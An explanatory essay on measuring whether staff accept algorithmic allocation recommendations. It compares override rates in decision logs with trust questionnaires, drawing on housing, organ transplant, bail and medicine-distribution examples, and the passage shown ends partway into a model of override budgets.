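# Override Rates and Questionnaires as Measures of Acceptance of Automated Allocation Decisions

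## What it means to accept an automated allocation, and two ways to measure it

An allocation decision assigns a limited resource, service or task to a person or place. It might determine who gets a vacant flat, a delivery round or an appointment with a support worker, or where a vaccine shipment goes. In some organisations, software recommends an allocation and a member of staff can change it. An override occurs when a person replaces the recommended allocation with another and the log records the change.

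Evaluators of automated allocation systems can measure whether staff accept the software's recommendations by counting overrides in the log or by giving staff a questionnaire. Both results are called acceptance, but they do not necessarily measure the same thing.

### Who makes the decision

Homelessness services are a real setting of this kind. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) model caseworkers who place each household in an emergency shelter by default or in transitional housing, which is scarcer and more stabilising. The default rule in their model gives a transitional place to the most vulnerable household. But caseworkers often have to answer for whether the households they place stay housed, so they sometimes prefer a less vulnerable household that would gain more. The default recommendation may come from a points score, a rule of thumb or an algorithm, and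 the caseworker can depart from it in each case.

The caseworker formally decides, then, but how much they actually decide depends on the workflow. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a common set of terms: a person "in the loop" approves each decision, a person "on the loop" monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a person "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance. In a housing office with in-the-loop approval, nobody would get a flat until an officer clicked to confirm. In an on-the-loop office, the recommendations might take effect at five o'clock unless an officer stopped them, so an officer who was out on visits all day would have "accepted" every one. In both cases, logged acceptance means only that a recommendation took effect without an override, whether or not anyone examined it. An override rate doesn't apply to an over-the-loop manager,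 who has no individual cases to override.

The order of the steps matters too. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux, 2021) describes experiments in which participants see a recommendation immediately and accept or reject it, and others in which they have to ask for one. In a two-step workflow, participants make their own decision, then see the recommendation and decide again. This records their initial decision, but Vereschak and colleagues note that the workflow is rare outside the laboratory.

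Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also gives the people who oversee a high-risk system the power to "disregard, override or reverse the output". In the United Kingdom, the rules on automated decisions apply only to significant decisions about a person made without meaningful human involvement, according to a summary by the law firm Wiggin. Another firm, Keystone Law, explains that involvement is meaningful only if the reviewer can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change the outcome. An officer's authority to change outcomes does not, however, explain why she leaves most of them alone.

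### Four things that "acceptance" can mean

An officer who says that she accepts the software's allocations might mean one of several things. She might agree with a particular allocation, having looked at the case and judged that the recommended household is the right one. She might trust the system, which is an attitude towards it. She might follow the system or leave it in charge, which is behaviour that researchers call reliance. Or she might approve of the office's policy of using it.

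Researchers on human–AI trust most often borrow their definition of trust from *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and leaves that individual vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine. Vereschak and colleagues point out that "confidence" is the better word when nothing is at stake, and that someone who follows advice while expecting no good from it does not trust it. In this sense, a housing officer trusts the software only if she expects a good allocation and would lose something she cares about from a bad one.

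Lee and See distinguish trust in automation from reliance on it, writing that trust "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance. They use a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. For example, an officer who believes that the software draws on complete medical records therefore trusts it, intends to follow it, and confirms its recommendation. Something can interrupt this sequence at any point. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automated system and intend to use it but lack the time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

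Trust and compliance can each occur without the other. Vereschak and colleagues imagine a seriously ill patient whose doctor proposes a treatment. The patient may trust the doctor but be unable to afford the treatment, or may follow the advice without trust because there is no alternative. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, likewise observe that people sometimes have to rely on software they do not trust much. They add that a decision that matches the advice does not show how the advice influenced the person who made it, since that person might have chosen the same thing anyway.

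A single example can show how all four meanings differ. The software recommends a ground-floor flat for a man who uses a walking frame.

A housing officer may agree with an allocation without supporting the software or carrying out the allocation. She thinks the flat clearly suits the applicant, but she also thinks the software chose it by luck, and she wants the office to stop using the software. She gives the flat to someone else because her supervisor has reserved ground-floor flats for people leaving hospital.

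Or she may trust the software without accepting it in any other sense. She generally expects it to serve her applicants well, but the man rang this morning to say he is moving in with his daughter, so she thinks this recommendation is wrong and overrides it. She also objects on principle to software whose results applicants cannot question.

She may merely follow the allocation. She thinks the man is the wrong choice, distrusts the software and wants it removed, but she clicks to confirm because nineteen people are in the waiting room.

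Or she may approve only of having the software, because it leaves a trail that auditors can inspect. She expects it to make poor recommendations until someone cleans up the medical data, and she overrides this one because she thinks it is poor.

Three of these versions leave an override in the log. In the other, the log records an acceptance, even though she thought the allocation was wrong, distrusted the software and wanted to get rid of it.

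Researchers do not always follow these distinctions in the terms they use. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, list a "compliance/agreement rate" among the behavioural measures, where "agreement" refers to what people did, not what they judged. Vereschak and colleagues use "compliance" for following a recommendation and "reliance" only for asking for one. Anyone comparing two papers on acceptance therefore needs to check what each set of researchers counted.

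### A housing office with two numbers

In a hypothetical housing office, software makes 1,000 recommendations. Staff could override any of them, and they override 60. The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of recommendations that a person could have overridden, which here is 60/1,000, or 6%. The manager subtracts this from 100% and reports 94% agreement. The office also surveys its staff, and most choose answers near the middle of the scale on the questions about trust.

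The manager thinks the staff have accepted the system, but someone who had only the survey would say they are putting up with it. Which view, if either, is right?

Both might be, since they concern different things. Staff could examine every case, find the recommendation right 940 times and still be wary of the next one. But the manager's figure also rests on a substitution, because it turns 940 logged acceptances into 940 judgements. To get from one to the other, an evaluator would have to subtract the cases in which staff disagreed but let the recommendation stand (*d*) and the cases that nobody examined (*u*). She would then add the cases in which staff agreed with the recommendation but overrode it for some other reason (*o*):

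agreements = 940 − *d* − *u* + *o*

If all three quantities are zero, the manager is right. If *d* is 100, *u* is 200 and *o* is 10, staff agreed with 650 allocations, or 65%. An ordinary override log doesn't include any of these quantities.

Survey answers can also be hard to interpret. A middling answer may accurately report middling trust, or it may come from someone who has never thought much about the matter or who suspects that the manager will read the form. Because the answer is about the system as a whole, it doesn't show how many of the 1,000 allocations the respondent thought were right. Kohn and colleagues hold that researchers cannot observe trust and must infer it. In their scheme, questionnaires provide evidence about the attitude, while counts of what people did provide evidence about the behaviour that may follow from it.

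### What would show that a measure is valid

Agreement and trust are constructs, the psychologists' term for attributes that nobody can observe directly. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) uses socioeconomic status as an example. Researchers sometimes use income as a proxy for it, which places an artist with a fortune but hardly any earnings far too low. The researchers may have recorded the artist's income correctly, but they were wrong to treat it as a measure of socioeconomic status.

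A measure is reliable to the degree that it gives the same result when repeated under the same conditions. Classical test theory treats an observed score *X* as a true score *T* plus an error *E*, and defines reliability as the variance of *T* divided by the variance of *X*. This ratio is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences. Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience who scored 6 out of 100 for effectiveness one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much, so the scoring model looks unreliable.

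Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is said to measure. For example, repeated height readings with an unbiased ruler vary a little, but their average approaches the true height. People tend to overstate their height on dating profiles, however, and averaging more profiles does not remove the exaggeration. *SPHERE* (2025), a guide to evaluating human–AI systems, notes that measures can be reliable without being valid. This could easily be true of the housing office's override rate. If the 1,000 cases are independent of one another, chance alone would rarely move the rate outside a range of about 4.5% to 7.5%. The rate could then stay near 6% month after month because staff agree with nearly every allocation, or because a tedious override form consistently discourages them from overriding.

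Specialists still dispute the exact definition of validity, as Bandalos (2018) notes in *Measurement Theory and Applications for the Social Sciences*. But it is widely held, as Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, that validity belongs to the interpretation and use of a score, not to the test that produced it. So we can't judge whether an override rate is valid until someone specifies what it is supposed to measure. Using it to measure how often staff replace recommendations requires little more than a sound log, while using it to measure agreement requires a good deal of supporting evidence.

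Peh and colleagues describe two ways such support can fail. A measure may leave out part of the construct, as a trust questionnaire would if it had questions about accuracy but none about what the respondent stands to lose. Or scores may depend on something other than the construct, as an override rate would if it fell whenever the queue grew.

Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree and distinguish seven kinds of evidence for it. The table applies them to the manager's claim.

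| Kind of evidence | What an evaluator checks | What would support "94% agreement" |
|---|---|---|
| Face | The results look plausible | People who know the caseload find the figure believable |
| Content | The measure covers the whole construct and nothing else | Each logged acceptance reflects a judgement that someone made about the case |
| Convergent | Results correlate with an established measure of the same construct | Officers who override less also call more allocations right when they review the cases independently |
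| Discriminant | Results do not track other constructs | The rate stays put when the override form gets longer |
| Predictive | Results forecast related facts that the measure leaves out | Officers who rarely override pick the same households when the software is down |
| Hypothesis | Results bear out what theory leads one to expect | Overrides rise when the recommendations get plainly worse |
| Consequential | Using the measure has acceptable effects | Staff do not stop overriding once the manager starts publishing the rate |

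The manager's claim depends on a series of inferences, and Peh and colleagues describe validation as an argument in which every inference needs its own evidence. The first inference, from the log to the figure of 6%, assumes that staff recorded every reversal and did not fix some by telephone. The second, from these 1,000 cases to the office's work in general, assumes that the cases were typical. The third is that staff agreed with the allocations they did not override, and the fourth is that the office should keep the system or give it more to do. An audit of the log would address the first inference, and a longer run of cases would address the second. The manager has offered no evidence for the third.

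The staff survey is not well suited to provide that evidence. Jacobs and Wallach warn that comparing a measure with others that nobody has properly validated can create a false sense of security. The survey questions were also about trust, whereas the manager's claim is about agreement with particular allocations. The lukewarm answers therefore do not refute the 94% figure, nor would enthusiastic answers have proved it.

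## Counting overrides in a decision log

The housing manager got 6% by dividing 60 overrides by 1,000 recommendations. Someone first had to decide which events to count as overrides and which recommendations to include in the total. Other equally defensible choices would have given her a different rate.

Organ transplantation in the United States is a useful example because officials there have had to settle these matters in public. When a donor kidney becomes available, an algorithm ranks the eligible patients, mainly by waiting time. *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort* calls this list the match run and explains that transplant centres normally hear about the kidney in that order. But staff at the organ procurement organisation sometimes skip patients and place the kidney further down the list. Wilkerson (2025), in *AOOS Workgroup Update*, puts such "out of sequence"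 allocation at about 1% in 2019 and about 18% in 2024.

### Reversals, edits, delays and workarounds

An officer who gives the flat to a different household has clearly overridden the software. It is less clear how to count an officer who gives the recommended household another flat in the same building, delays the decision for a week, or confirms the recommendation and then changes the arrangement by telephone.

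The American transplant system has two definitions of an out-of-sequence allocation. Under *Staying Compliant*, a notice from the federal Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), an allocation is out of sequence when it departs from the match run and is inconsistent with policy. The second definition, which analysts use to find such allocations in the data, relies on bypass codes that staff enter to record why they skipped a patient. The national transplant network, OPTN, pointed out that some allocations identified by these codes are consistent with policy. HRSA (2025) replied that this was not a concern for a definition made up of codes. That approach is sensible for an override rate too, because an evaluator can count departures from a ranking without first ruling on whether each one was proper.

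A count based on codes depends on what staff choose to enter. In an earlier letter, HRSA (2025) told OPTN that the share of organs skipped with an "Other, specify" code had risen substantially since 2021, and asked it to discuss including such codes. Leaving them all out would miss some out-of-sequence allocations, but counting them all would include patients whom staff skipped for unrelated reasons. *Impact of Cold Ischemia Time on Allograft Survival and Policy*, a study of kidney transplants, counts an "other" code only if the accompanying note contains "expedited", "open offer" or "out of sequence". This rule misses out-of-sequence allocations that staff describe in other words, such as "went straight to the local centre".

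Staff told a data committee that an organ can count as out of sequence because one patient accepted it, even though another patient receives the transplant, according to a meeting summary from OPTN (2025). Something similar could happen in a housing office. Suppose an officer offers a flat to a family of her own choosing, the family turns it down, and the flat goes to the household that the software recommended. The tenancy register would show no departure from the recommendation. An evaluator who wants to know what the officer decided should still count an override, because the family's refusal doesn't change her decision.

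Research on hospital prescribing alerts, though not about allocation decisions, shows how an analyst can miss a workaround. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* counts an alert as overridden if the doctor left the prescription unchanged or issued an identical one for the same patient within 48 hours. The researchers added the second criterion after noticing that many doctors who had complied with an alert later prescribed the same thing again. To catch the equivalent in housing, an analyst would have to compare the decision log with the tenancy register and choose a time limit, perhaps two weeks.

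Delays are harder to classify, because an officer who postpones a decision may doubt the recommendation or may only be waiting for a document, so it is usually best to count them separately. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert about high blood pressure that let clinicians accept a suggested order, override it with a reason, or put it off until the patient's next visit. Clicking "accept" put the order in a basket, where the clinician could sign it, leave it pending or cancel it, so an analyst who looked only at the first click would count some cancelled orders as acceptances.

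### Which recommendations to divide by

An override rate should include only recommendations that a person could have overridden. If a court order fixes a placement or the household has already withdrawn, the officer has nothing to decide, and counting the case makes the rate look lower.

Cases can also be missing from the data. HRSA's *Sample OPO Allocation Compliance Report*, which describes a hypothetical organ procurement organisation, shows 156 out-of-sequence allocations among 856, or 18.2%. But the dataset leaves out organs that staff never offered and organs that nobody accepted. If staff skipped patients to place a kidney quickly and every centre still refused it, the attempt would not be counted in either figure. HRSA asked OPTN how to treat match runs that produced responses but no acceptance, and the answer could change the rate considerably if staff tend to skip patients when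 an organ is hard to place.

The override rate also depends on the unit counted. The 856 allocations in the sample report involved 866 organs, because one allocation can place more than one organ. Counting organs barely changes the rate, which becomes 18.0%. In other settings the difference could be large. Suppose the housing software runs every night and recommends the same household for the same flat five nights in a row. The officer ignores the recommendation four times, then gives the flat to someone else. Her override rate is 20% if each night's recommendation is counted separately, but 100% if the five are counted as one. OPTN's committee had to consider the same problem for organs that appear on several match runs.

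Evaluators who count overrides too soon could also miss some that staff have made but not yet coded. Organ procurement organisations have 30 days to report the outcomes of their offers, and the committee noted that staff often enter bypass codes afterwards. HRSA therefore leaves the most recent month out of its reports.

### One log, six rates

The following invented log covers twelve recommendations in a housing office. The software recommends either a hostel room or a self-contained flat, which is scarcer. Recommendations take effect at five o'clock unless an officer changes them.

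| Household | Recommendation | Did an officer open the case? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Flat | Yes | Officer confirmed |
| B | Room | Yes | Officer confirmed |
| C | Flat | Yes | Officer gave a room instead |
| D | Room | Yes | Officer gave a flat instead |
| E | Room | No | Took effect at five |
| F | Room | No | Took effect at five |
| G | Flat | No | Took effect at five |
| H | Flat | Yes | Officer gave another flat in the same building |
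| I | Room | Yes | Officer waited a week, then confirmed |
| J | Room | Yes | Officer confirmed, then moved the household to a flat by telephone |
| K | Flat | No | Household had already withdrawn |
| L | Flat | No | A court order fixed the placement |

A strict count would include only C and D, where the officer recorded a change from one type of housing to the other. A broader count would add the swapped flat, the delay and the telephone move. An analyst could divide either count by all twelve recommendations, the ten that staff could have overridden, or the seven that an officer opened.

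| Overrides counted | Of all 12 | Of the 10 that staff could override | Of the 7 that an officer opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and D | 17% | 20% | 29% |
| C, D, H, I and J | 42% | 50% | 71% |

The rate ranges from 17% to 71% even without any counting errors. For routine monitoring, 20% is a reasonable headline figure, since staff had the chance to change all ten recommendations and recorded both changes. If officers allocate particular homes, not just types of home, the swapped flat also counts, and the figure is 30%. Publishing the counts behind the rate lets other people recalculate it.

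Dividing by opened cases fixes a problem in the manager's 94%, which counted unexamined recommendations as approved by staff. In the invented log, three of the ten recommendations took effect without anyone looking at them. Leaving them out gives the rate at which officers changed the recommendations they opened, but this isn't the rate they would have reached if they had examined every case. Officers with limited time may open the cases that seem odd, and they would probably find less to change in the rest. Opening a case also doesn't prove that anyone read it. An ordinary log can only separate the cases that officers certainly didn't examine from those they may have examined.

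### Overrides in opposite directions

In the same log, household C went from a flat to a room and household D from a room to a flat. These changes cancel out in the total number of flats, so a manager who compared only the totals would miss both. A pooled override rate counts both changes but doesn't show their direction. Separate rates for each direction, each divided by the number of cases where that change was possible, are more informative. Among the cases that staff could override, they recorded changes from a flat to a room in one of four (25%) and from a room to a flat in one of six (17%).

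Pokharel and colleagues counted overrides by direction in homelessness placements in St. Louis, inferring them from a reconstructed rule. For each additional household that had left emergency shelter in the previous week, the odds that a caseworker moved someone down from transitional housing to shelter were 2.6% higher, and the odds of a move the other way were 2.9% lower. The pooled override rate hardly changed because these associations offset each other. An evaluator with only the pooled rate would have concluded that free shelter beds made no difference to how caseworkers used their discretion.

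Pooling can also hide how often people reject one kind of recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which concerned bail, not allocation. A risk assessment tool recommended either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets an arrested person go without paying a deposit. The judge departed from 232 of the 948 recommendations shown (24%), but the rate was 48% for cash bail (162 of 335) and 11% for a signature bond (70 of 613).

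An overall override rate also depends on the mix of cases. In HRSA's sample report, the out-of-sequence rate is 10.2% for hearts and 19.7% for kidneys. If the organisation handled more hearts and fewer kidneys next year, its overall rate would fall even if staff treated each type of organ as before. Rates vary even more for prescribing alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found override rates of 82% to 96.8% for alerts about doses and 2.1% to 87.1% for alerts about prescribing to older patients. Two hospitals could have very different overall rates only because their software issues a different mix of alerts.

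### When the recommendation is a quantity

Many allocation systems recommend an amount. If the software suggests sending 100 packets of a medicine to a clinic and the pharmacist sends 98, she has changed the recommendation, but it would be odd to count this the same as sending none.

*Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning* (Chung, Bayoh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that five districts in Sierra Leone began using in 2023. The system recommended how much of each free medicine or medical supply every health facility should get, and planners could override it. District pharmacists had often made large adjustments to the figures from an earlier spreadsheet because they thought the figures did not reflect what facilities needed.

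To measure how closely staff followed the new system, the researchers collected the pharmacists' allocation documents by hand and checked them against warehouse invoices. They normalised the quantities for each pairing of a facility with a product, took the absolute difference between what the system had recommended and what staff allocated, and averaged the results across all the pairs. In symbols:

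*D* = (1/*n*) × Σ |*qᵢ* − *rᵢ*|

Here *n* is the number of pairs, *qᵢ* is the normalised quantity staff allocated for pair *i*, and *rᵢ* is the normalised quantity the system recommended. The vertical bars denote absolute value, so an extra box at one clinic does not cancel out a missing box at another.

| District | Average normalised absolute difference |
|---|---|
| Pujehun | 0.109 |
| Kono | 0.073 |
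| Karene | 0.039 |
| Falaba | 0.028 |
| Tonkolili | 0.000 |

Subtracting these values from 1 gives the overlap between actual and recommended allocations, which Chung and colleagues report as 0.89 to 1.

Pujehun's 0.109 is an average normalised difference, so it should not be read as an override rate of 10.9%. Suppose the software recommends 100 packets for each of ten clinics, and an analyst normalises by dividing by the recommended amount. One pharmacist adds ten packets at each of five clinics and removes ten at each of the other five. Another moves 50 packets from one clinic to another and leaves the other eight alone. The average difference is 0.10 in both cases, but the first pharmacist changed all ten recommendations and the second changed only two. Evaluators would do better to report both the share of quantities that staff changed and the average size of the change.

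The measure also counts departures that nobody intended as corrections. Chung and colleagues think the larger differences in Kono and Pujehun were probably due to logistical and communication problems during the launch. If so, the figures may overstate how often pharmacists there rejected a recommended quantity. Tonkolili's 0.000 is just as hard to interpret, because staff could have produced it either by checking and accepting every figure or by copying them all into the allocation document unchecked.

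### Match rates, switch rates and reliance

Laboratory researchers usually have more to work with than a housing office does. In a two-step workflow, they know what each person decided before seeing the recommendation. Raees and Papangelis, who reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice appropriately, found that 20 used this kind of sequence. They list formulas for the common measures, including these four:

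match rate = final decisions identical to the recommendation ÷ all final decisions

switch rate = decisions switched to the recommendation ÷ initial disagreements

over-reliance = correct decisions changed to incorrect ones because of the advice ÷ initial disagreements

under-reliance = incorrect final decisions despite correct advice ÷ initial disagreements

Raees and Papangelis call the match rate the "agreement fraction". When every case has a recommendation and every departure counts as an override, this rate is 100% minus the override rate. The switch rate can't be calculated from an ordinary log because it requires an initial decision.

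Suppose an officer chooses between a room and a flat in each of 100 cases, first alone and then with the software's recommendation, and a panel later establishes which choice was right.

| Recommendation | Officer's first decision | Cases | Switches to the recommendation | Keeps first decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 55 | – | 55 |
| Right | Wrong | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| Wrong | Right | 12 | 3 | 9 |
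| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | – | 8 |

Her final decision matches the recommendation in 55 + 10 + 3 + 8 = 76 cases, a match rate of 76%. She disagreed at first in 37 cases and switched in 13 of them, a switch rate of 35%. By the formulas above, her over-reliance is 3/37, or 8%, and her under-reliance is 15/37, or 41%.

Other researchers would report quite different figures for the same officer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that studies often measure reliance separately for good and bad outputs. The officer accepted 11 of the software's 20 wrong recommendations, so her over-reliance is 55%. She overrode 15 of its 80 correct ones, so her under-reliance is 19%. These figures make her look far too trusting, whereas the earlier ones made her look stubborn.

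Most of the gap in over-reliance comes from the eight cases in which the officer and the software made the same mistake. Raees and Papangelis describe a "traditional view" in which such cases count as over-reliance because the person accepted bad advice. What they call the "appropriateness view" excludes these cases because the advice changed nothing, and uses two rates instead. Relative AI reliance is how often the officer corrected a wrong first decision when the software was right, here 10 out of 25 times, or 40%. Relative self-reliance is how often she kept a right first decision when the software was wrong, here 9 out of 12 times, or 75%. These rates better show how she responds to advice because they cover only the cases in which she and the software differed and one of them was right.

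Real decisions show a similar pattern. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. People's first decisions differed from the AI's in about a third of cases. In those cases, they took the AI's advice 34% of the time when it was correct, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when the AI was wrong. These figures imply that people switched to the AI's answer in about 29% of disagreements. If they kept the first decisions that already matched the advice, their final decisions would match it about 76% of the time. So people can match the advice in three-quarters of cases while rejecting it most of the times it contradicts them.

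Over-reliance and under-reliance are hard to use for allocation because they require someone to know which decision was correct. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have mostly studied these measures on tasks with a fixed right answer. A housing office can see how a household fares in the flat it got, but not how another household would have fared there. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe the same difficulty, known as the selective labels problem, in bail cases, where the judge's decision determines which outcome anyone can observe. Match and switch rates can be calculated without knowing which decision was correct, but they don't show whether following the software was a good idea.

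### Would they have chosen the same anyway?

Part of any match rate is overlap, meaning cases in which the person would have made the recommended choice without help. An organisation that can't ask people for a decision before showing them the recommendation can still estimate the overlap by hiding the recommendation in randomly chosen cases. The software still calculates a recommendation for these cases, so the match rate in this control group shows how often people make the recommended choice unprompted.

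In the Wisconsin bail trial, the judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge saw it and in 69.9% (659 of 943) when the judge did not. The difference is 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. The 75.5% match rate alone doesn't show how often the judge followed the tool, because most of those decisions would have been the same without it.

Some decisions will match the tool's recommendations by chance, even without shared judgement. The judge imposed cash bail in about a quarter of the control cases, and the tool recommended it in just over a third. If the judge had decided at random in those proportions, the decisions would have matched the recommendations about 57% of the time. With only two options, a fairly high match rate is weak evidence of shared judgement or acceptance. The same rate would be stronger evidence in an office where the software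 picks one household out of forty.

The control group also helps explain why the judge rejected so many cash bail recommendations. When the judge did not see the recommendations, the decisions differed from 57% of those for cash bail and 15% of those for a signature bond. When the judge did see them, the figures were 48% and 11%. So the judge was already more lenient than the tool, and seeing its recommendations narrowed the gap a little.

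An evaluator can turn the two match rates into an estimated switch rate. If *m*₁ is the match rate with the recommendation and *m*₀ is the match rate without it, then 1 − *m*₀ is the share of cases in which people would have chosen differently on their own:

estimated switch rate = (*m*₁ − *m*₀) / (1 − *m*₀)

For the bail trial this gives 5.6/30.1, or about 19%. Berger and colleagues used the same ratio for studies in which different people decided with and without advice, but they calculated it for each case. If 40% of the control group and 30% of the advised group chose differently from the AI on a case, the estimated acceptance for that case would be 10/40, or 25%. They set the figure to zero when the whole control group agreed with the AI, and also when the advised group disagreed with it more often than the control group did. The zeros for unanimous cases lower the average, although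 those cases had no disagreement to resolve. Replacing negative values with zero raises the average, because chance shifts towards the advice still count and chance shifts away from it do not.

Even without such adjustments, the ratio measures only net movement. If the recommendation moves ten officers towards the recommended option and ten others away from it, the estimate is zero. Comparing cases with and without a recommendation is also harder in allocation than in bail, because decisions in one group can more easily affect those in the other. An officer who gives the last flat to one household, for example, makes it unavailable to every other household.

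A control group also cannot show whether the judge changed those decisions because the tool was persuasive or because going along with it was easier. Both would raise the match rate by the same amount.

### What an override rate leaves open

To estimate disagreement from overrides, an evaluator has to know what people do when they disagree. Let *o* be the override rate and *d* the share of cases in which the person disagrees with the recommendation. (In the formula for the manager's 94%, these letters stood for numbers of cases.) Let *a* be the chance that someone overrides when they disagree, and *s* the chance that they override when they agree.

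Suppose that staff examine *N* recommendations. They disagree with *dN* of them and override a fraction *a* of those, which makes *adN* overrides. They agree with the other (1 − *d*)*N* and override a fraction *s*, which makes *s*(1 − *d*)*N* more. Adding the two and dividing by *N* gives the override rate:

*o* = *d*·*a* + (1 − *d*)·*s*

The manager knows *o*, which is 6%, but there are three unknowns on the other side. Very different offices could have produced her figure.

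| Disagreement (*d*) | Acts on disagreement (*a*) | Overrides despite agreeing (*s*) | Override rate (*o*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1 | 0 | 6% |
| 60% | 0.1 | 0 | 6% |
| 0% | any value | 0.06 | 6% |

Three offices each override 60 of 1,000 recommendations but differ in *d*, the share of recommendations that staff think are wrong. Where *d* is 6%, staff think 60 are wrong and change all of them. Where *d* is 60%, they think 600 are wrong but change only 60. Where *d* is zero, they agree with every recommendation and override 60 for another reason, such as a supervisor's instruction.

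Rearranging the equation shows what the manager would need in order to work out disagreement from her log:

*d* = (*o* − *s*) / (*a* − *s*)

If she could be sure that nobody overrides a recommendation they agree with, *s* would be zero and disagreement could be anywhere from 6% to 100%, depending on *a*. Without that assurance, disagreement could also be below 6%. If staff are as likely to override when they agree as when they disagree, *a* equals *s*, the formula divides by zero, and the override rate contains no information about disagreement. An audit that asks staff for their own judgement on a sample of cases can estimate *d*, *a* and *s*.

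Unexamined recommendations need one more term, because nobody has agreed or disagreed with them. If *u* is the share that nobody examined, and staff override none of these, the rate across all recommendations is:

*o* = (1 − *u*) × [*d*·*a* + (1 − *d*)·*s*]

The manager's 6% could, for example, come from an office where staff left 200 of the 1,000 recommendations unexamined. They disagreed with 150 of the other 800 and overrode 50 of those. They also overrode 10 of the 650 they agreed with. Then *u* = 20%, *d* = 18.75%, *a* = 1/3 and *s* ≈ 1.5%, and the formula gives 6%.

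The same equation shows why a steady override rate is weak evidence that nothing has changed. When *a* and *s* stay fixed, each extra percentage point of disagreement among examined cases raises the override rate for those cases by only *a* − *s* points. If staff act on one disagreement in ten and never override when they agree, a doubling of disagreement from 20% to 40% would raise the override rate from 2% to 4%. If staff also became half as likely to act on their disagreement, the rate would stay at 2%.

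## When people accept allocations they disagree with

In 2014, Polish job centres began using software that sorted unemployed people into three groups. A person's group determined what help they could apply for, but clerks could override the software's result. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article about the system's use and eventual withdrawal, early statistics showed that clerks did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. Yet in the government's evaluation, 44% of local job centres said the profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed.

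These figures don't show how many people the clerks thought were in the wrong group. A job centre might find the groups accurate but useless, perhaps because it had little to offer people in the third group, who faced the most serious difficulties. But clerks who overrode only 1% of results could still have disagreed with many more. If they disagreed with one result in five, and never overrode a result they agreed with, they overrode only about one in twenty of the results they disagreed with.

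AlgorithmWatch gives two reasons for the low rate. Clerks mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, but they also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. Some clerks may therefore have let a decision stand without forming an opinion about it, and others may have done so when they were sure the software was wrong, but the log would record both as acceptances.

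### What an override costs

An officer who disagrees with a recommendation may still accept it if overriding it is too much trouble. In a housing office, confirming might take one click, while overriding means finding another eligible household and writing a paragraph justifying the change. If this takes ten minutes and thirty people are waiting, she will probably override only when she thinks the recommendation is badly wrong. The log will then omit her milder disagreements.

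The British Home Office uses a tool called IPIC that recommends what immigration officials should do next in a case. IPIC mostly concerns enforcement rather than allocation, but it shows how a workflow can make accepting a recommendation easier than rejecting it. Privacy International, a campaign group that obtained documents about the tool, found that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. When the group announced a complaint about the tool, it also quoted lawyers who say that officials sometimes accept recommendations without recording any reasons.

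The Home Office told the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, that accepting a recommendation means the action is appropriate and rejecting it means it is not. It also said that staff have no targets for either. But an official who doubts that an action is appropriate can still accept it to avoid writing an explanation. None of these sources shows how often that happens.

Some offices might also require a supervisor's consent for an override. Suppose that housing officers disagree with 100 recommendations and ask to change 40 of them, and their supervisor approves 20. If the log records only completed changes, it will show 20 overrides and none of the other 80 disagreements. Officers who expect a refusal may also stop asking, which would make the supervisor seem increasingly satisfied with the software. Recording refused requests would recover some of the missing disagreements, but not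 those that officers never raised.

Blame can discourage an override even when the officer is confident. Suppose she thinks the recommended tenancy has a 20% chance of failing and her own choice has a 10% chance, so she ought to override. If her manager investigates every failed tenancy that followed an override but none that followed a confirmed recommendation, overriding gives her a 10% chance of being investigated and confirming gives her none. Under guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor, as summarised by the law firm Fox Rothschild (2025), people who oversee automated decisions should have the authority and ability to act independently "without fear of repercussions".

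The difficulty of overriding a decision varies between offices that use the same software. *How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish system, finds that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all shape how frontline staff oversee it. The Berlin research institute HIIG notes that the rules made it difficult to change a person's group. AlgorithmWatch reports that in many areas the computer effectively made the decision, while in others its result was only one part of a broader assessment. The national override rate of just under 1% therefore combines offices where an override may have meant quite different things.

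In most allocation systems, confirming a decision is easier than overriding it, so override rates tend to understate disagreement. The reverse can also be true, as with prescribing alerts that a doctor can dismiss with a click.

### Saving overrides for later cases

An override can also use up something the officer will want later. She may have only a few places to give out, or a manager who tolerates only a few overrides a month. Pokharel and colleagues represent this as a budget in which a caseworker handles *T* cases and can override at most *K* of them.

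In each case of their basic model, two households arrive and one place is available. The default rule gives it to the more vulnerable household. The caseworker knows how much each household would benefit and wants to maximize the total benefit. Her gain from overriding, *G*, is the less vulnerable household's benefit minus the more vulnerable household's, or zero if this is negative. She disagrees with the default when *G* is positive, which happens in half the cases if benefits are unrelated to vulnerability.

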